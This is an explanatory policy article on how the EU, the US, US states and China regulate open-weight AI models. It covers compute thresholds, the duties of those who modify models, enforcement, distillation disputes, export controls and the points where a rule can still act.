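| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
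| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption exists because an open release already makes much about the model public. The release does not show what the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering training data and copyright remain.

To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider may not charge for any of this. The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence fails if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama 4's limit of 700 million monthly users therefore disqualifies it, although the clause affects only a handful of companies. The $20 million revenue clauses for Kimi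 K3 and Muse Spark Open probably disqualify them too. DeepSeek R1's MIT licence and Muse Glimmer's Apache licence meet the licence condition.

The European Commission accepts licence terms that forbid seriously dangerous uses, if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. Some models are therefore open source under European law but not under the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

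The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This equals about 440,000 petaFLOP/s-days, each of which is one day's work by a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is almost four times the threshold, so Meta would not get the exemption even if it changed the licence to Apache 2.0. Kimi K3, which uses about 104 billion weights per token, would cross the threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens. Meta used about that much text two years earlier, so K3 has very probably crossed it.

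However, computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet R1 is much better than Llama 3.1 405B at mathematics. The threshold may also cover too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities in February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found in April that it had not committed to an update.

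The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk uses. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Mayer Brown, still describes the open-source exemption in the same terms.

### When does someone who modifies a model take on a provider's duties?

The Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the person who made the change becomes the provider of the new version if

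computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

Almost no variant comes close to the one-third threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹, roughly one five-thousandth of that. Reaching the threshold would require training the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Meta reported about 31 million processor-hours for the original training, so this would take some 10 million hours and cost about $20 million at $2 an hour.

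People who modify a model often don't know how much computation was used to train the original. If they can't estimate it either, they use a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is a likely exception. Cursor says its further training of Kimi K2.5 used three times as much computation as the model's original training, which is nine times the Commission's threshold. The Commission expects more such cases as companies spend more on modifying models.

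A new provider's duties are mostly limited to what it changed in the model. For example, it must document the additional training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for assessing and reducing that risk.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls the rule a regulatory blind spot because removing a model's safeguards takes hardly any computation. This is a fair criticism of the numerical threshold, but the underlying test is broader, and the Commission could decide that a modification requiring little computation had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It would still have to find the person responsible, who may have used an anonymous Hugging Face account.

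The Commission explains the line by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above a third will change the risk. This implies that the provider of a model with systemic risk should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals. Testing only the model as shipped would then be too little.

One new ban applies no matter how little computation was used to make a variant. It prohibits AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban could apply to "nudifying" apps built on open image models. Its effect on bare weights is less certain, because the ban concerns systems and a file of weights is a model.

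### European enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, rather than €3 million.

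The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Such an order would require Meta to stop distributing the weights in Europe, and large hosting companies would probably follow, but it would not affect copies on private computers. Evaluating open weights before publication is therefore much more valuable than the power to recall them.

It is unclear how often the Commission can evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.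 The Commission does not appear to have announced a case against the developer of an open-weight model.

The staff can also learn of problems from complaints. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes separate channels for the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could use the channel for companies to complain about inadequate documentation, unless the model qualifies for the exemption.

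Providers of models that reached the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and they need not retrain a model where that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. These terms apply to many well-known models, including Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and the original DeepSeek R1. They do not apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released on 5 August 2025.

### American policy before Kimi K3

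In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing marginal risk and be ready to act.

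The Biden administration followed this approach in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Officials evidently saw little point in controlling models when foreigners could already download equivalents.

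A company that turned an open-weight model into a closed one could still need a licence to export it. The rule required a licence if the company's own training made up more than a quarter of the total computation and exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A quarter of the total equals a third of the computation used to train the original model, the same proportion as in the Commission's later rule for modified models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

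*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged American developers to release open-weight models but left the decision to them. One aim was for American models to become the standard in business and research abroad. The plan also directed the government to examine Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's positions.

### The dispute over Kimi K3 and distillation

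The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 put this policy in doubt. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models to protect national security and slow the spread of Chinese ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. This prospect led to the industry letter defending open weights and to Amodei's reply.

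Distillation is a common technique and is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended the practice in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

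Even if the accusation is correct, punishing a developer cannot remove what its published model has learned. A closed provider can act earlier by detecting and blocking accounts that request suspiciously many answers. Sanctions might deter later distillation, and their effect would depend on the model's licence. Treasury sanctions generally forbid Americans to do business with a sanctioned company, so they could stop a cloud company from paying Moonshot for the right to host Kimi K3. But a company that already has DeepSeek R1 under the MIT licence needs no further dealings with DeepSeek to use it.

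A ban on Chinese models would reach more users, but governments would first have to define a Chinese model. They would have to decide whether the definition covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is built on Meta's weights, and Composer 2, which is built on Kimi's. Like a licence, a ban would be much more effective against large companies than against a criminal with a private copy.

Other objections concern America's influence abroad. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models, because most can't afford to build their own. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's telecommunications strategy: developers give away the weights, sell the services around them and profit from the resulting dependence. That is a reason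 for America to offer good alternatives, but a much weaker reason to ban weights that an American company can run without buying anything from China.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

State laws apply to open and closed models alike. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as a release, so publishing its weights does too. Most open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 405B, fall below the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

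An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which they cannot do with copies that others have downloaded. After developers objected that this would make open releases impossible, the bill's sponsor limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Three proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

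| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The power to block helps only if the regulator acts before publication |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could stop the weights from coming out |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | Early warning, but disputes over who is liable for an altered copy |

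The MONITOR Act fits open weights best because the regulator would decide while the developer still has the only copy. However, the regulator could not undo a mistaken approval, and wrongly refusing a useful model would keep it from everyone. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would give developers a reason to be careful, but a court would have to decide whether the original model or someone's fine-tuning caused an accident. None of the bills would let the US government stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights.

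The administration has meanwhile begun its own system without a new law. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing of AI models under an unpublished framework. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, so open-weight developers could not be sure whether they needed clearance.

A licence requirement for publishing weights may also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building protections for speech into a licensing system either way. Those protections would matter most for open weights, because a licence to publish looks more like a restraint on speech than a licence to run a service does.

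### Support and control in China

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and openness, which some observers took as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control. China's regulation on generative AI also gives equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models but has not decided how to balance development and security.

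The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. The releases bring Chinese technology into workplaces abroad and help start-ups attract money and staff.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy. People in China must verify their identity to get online and to use the main platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise opposition. The weights also have some political censorship trained in. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger.

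China also has non-binding security guidance for developers. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 with the support of the country's internet regulator, warns that flaws in a base model can pass to the models built on it. China's binding rules mainly concern AI services offered to the public in China, so regulators there have more control over a hosted chatbot than over a model file downloaded abroad.

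On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that could change this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company could need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, and the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

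The draft therefore treats hosting more leniently than handing over the model, the opposite of what the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Much depends on how simplified licensing is applied to open weights. Little will change if it is a quick formality, but if officials examine each model, Beijing will have a formal way to stop a release before the files leave the country. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not stopped the largest releases.

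### Where can a rule still act?

A rule can apply at several points between training a model and misusing it.

| Point | What a rule could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to a regulator, safety tests, limits on chip sales | Methods become more efficient, and other countries may not join |
| Publication | Tests or approval before release | Applies only to developers the government can reach |
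| Hosting | Removal of files, monitoring, checks on customers | Private copies and hosts abroad |
| Cloud computing | Checks on people who rent many processors | Small models and cheap modifications need few processors |
| Use | Penalties and compensation for harm | Someone has to find the culprit, and the harm has already happened |

Governments can act on a hosted model much more easily than on an open-weight one, as American export controls have already shown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that the government lifted the order nearly three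 weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The order was clumsy, but it took effect at once and the government could reverse it, neither of which would be possible with published weights.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example, because a government can stop a shipment of processors, unlike a file that thousands of people already share. Even chip controls are imperfect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. DeepSeek also trained R1 under American chip restrictions.

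An article on Just Security argues that requiring export licences for open models would force developers to verify every recipient's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. The article proposes deciding model by model instead, so that most models could stay open.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also calls for abandoning export controls that don't work, and argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. Relying on these companies suits the largest models, because most people can use them only through a hosting company that could monitor its customers. Under the AI Act, a site that merely stores someone else's weights does not take on the provider's duties, so Europe would need other laws to require such monitoring.

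The advantage of regulating hosts and cloud companies will shrink as computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper hardware and more efficient models both contributed. An open-weight model that only a data centre can run today may run on hardware that fits in an office a few years later, and its weights will already be public.

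Some people can be held liable after a model is released. Gomes notes that companies offering modified models may have to pay for damage under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But the directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so hobbyists have almost no reason under it to test their variants, while companies have a strong one.

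### Could restrictions make the risks worse?

Gomes argues that if governments restricted open weights without offering a supervised alternative, regulators would see less of what people do with AI, while much of the risk would remain. Most countries can't train an advanced model, and only 30 have public cloud regions with the necessary processors. Faced with such restrictions, people in other countries would turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or developers outside Western rules.

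The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Besides chip smuggling, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers in which 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit of having them. We also can't infer much from workers secretly using chatbots about how a weapons programme would respond if a model were withheld. The argument is about access in general, so it is stronger against a ban on small models that a university in Brazil could adapt than against withholding one model that helps people make a biological weapon.

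The opposing article in Tech Policy Press also rejects bans on open models, calling them a terrible idea, but argues that open models should be subject to the duties that apply to closed ones. Ordinary use of either kind creates foreseeable risks, which the article says developers should have to reduce to an acceptable level. This would be harder for an open-weight developer, who can't add a filter later, so the article calls for more thorough testing before publication rather than a lower standard.

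The two positions are compatible for most models. A government could leave small and medium-sized models alone, require tests before the release of the most capable ones, and pay for supervised access where a release would be too dangerous. The positions conflict when a model fails the tests but a similar one is already available from another country. Gomes would expect users to turn to the foreign model if the release were refused, but the Tech Policy Press author would still hold the developer to its duty.

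Gomes proposes moving control into the hardware. Processors would carry a mechanism to record or limit what they run, and an international body would check compliance, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. This could allow the weights to circulate while making large-scale misuse harder to hide. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties pose problems. Millions of existing processors have no such mechanism, and one that recorded what people run on their own computers would give governments a powerful surveillance tool. Limiting the scheme to data centres would avoid much of that surveillance, but it would miss the small variants that people already use at home for fraud and sexual images.
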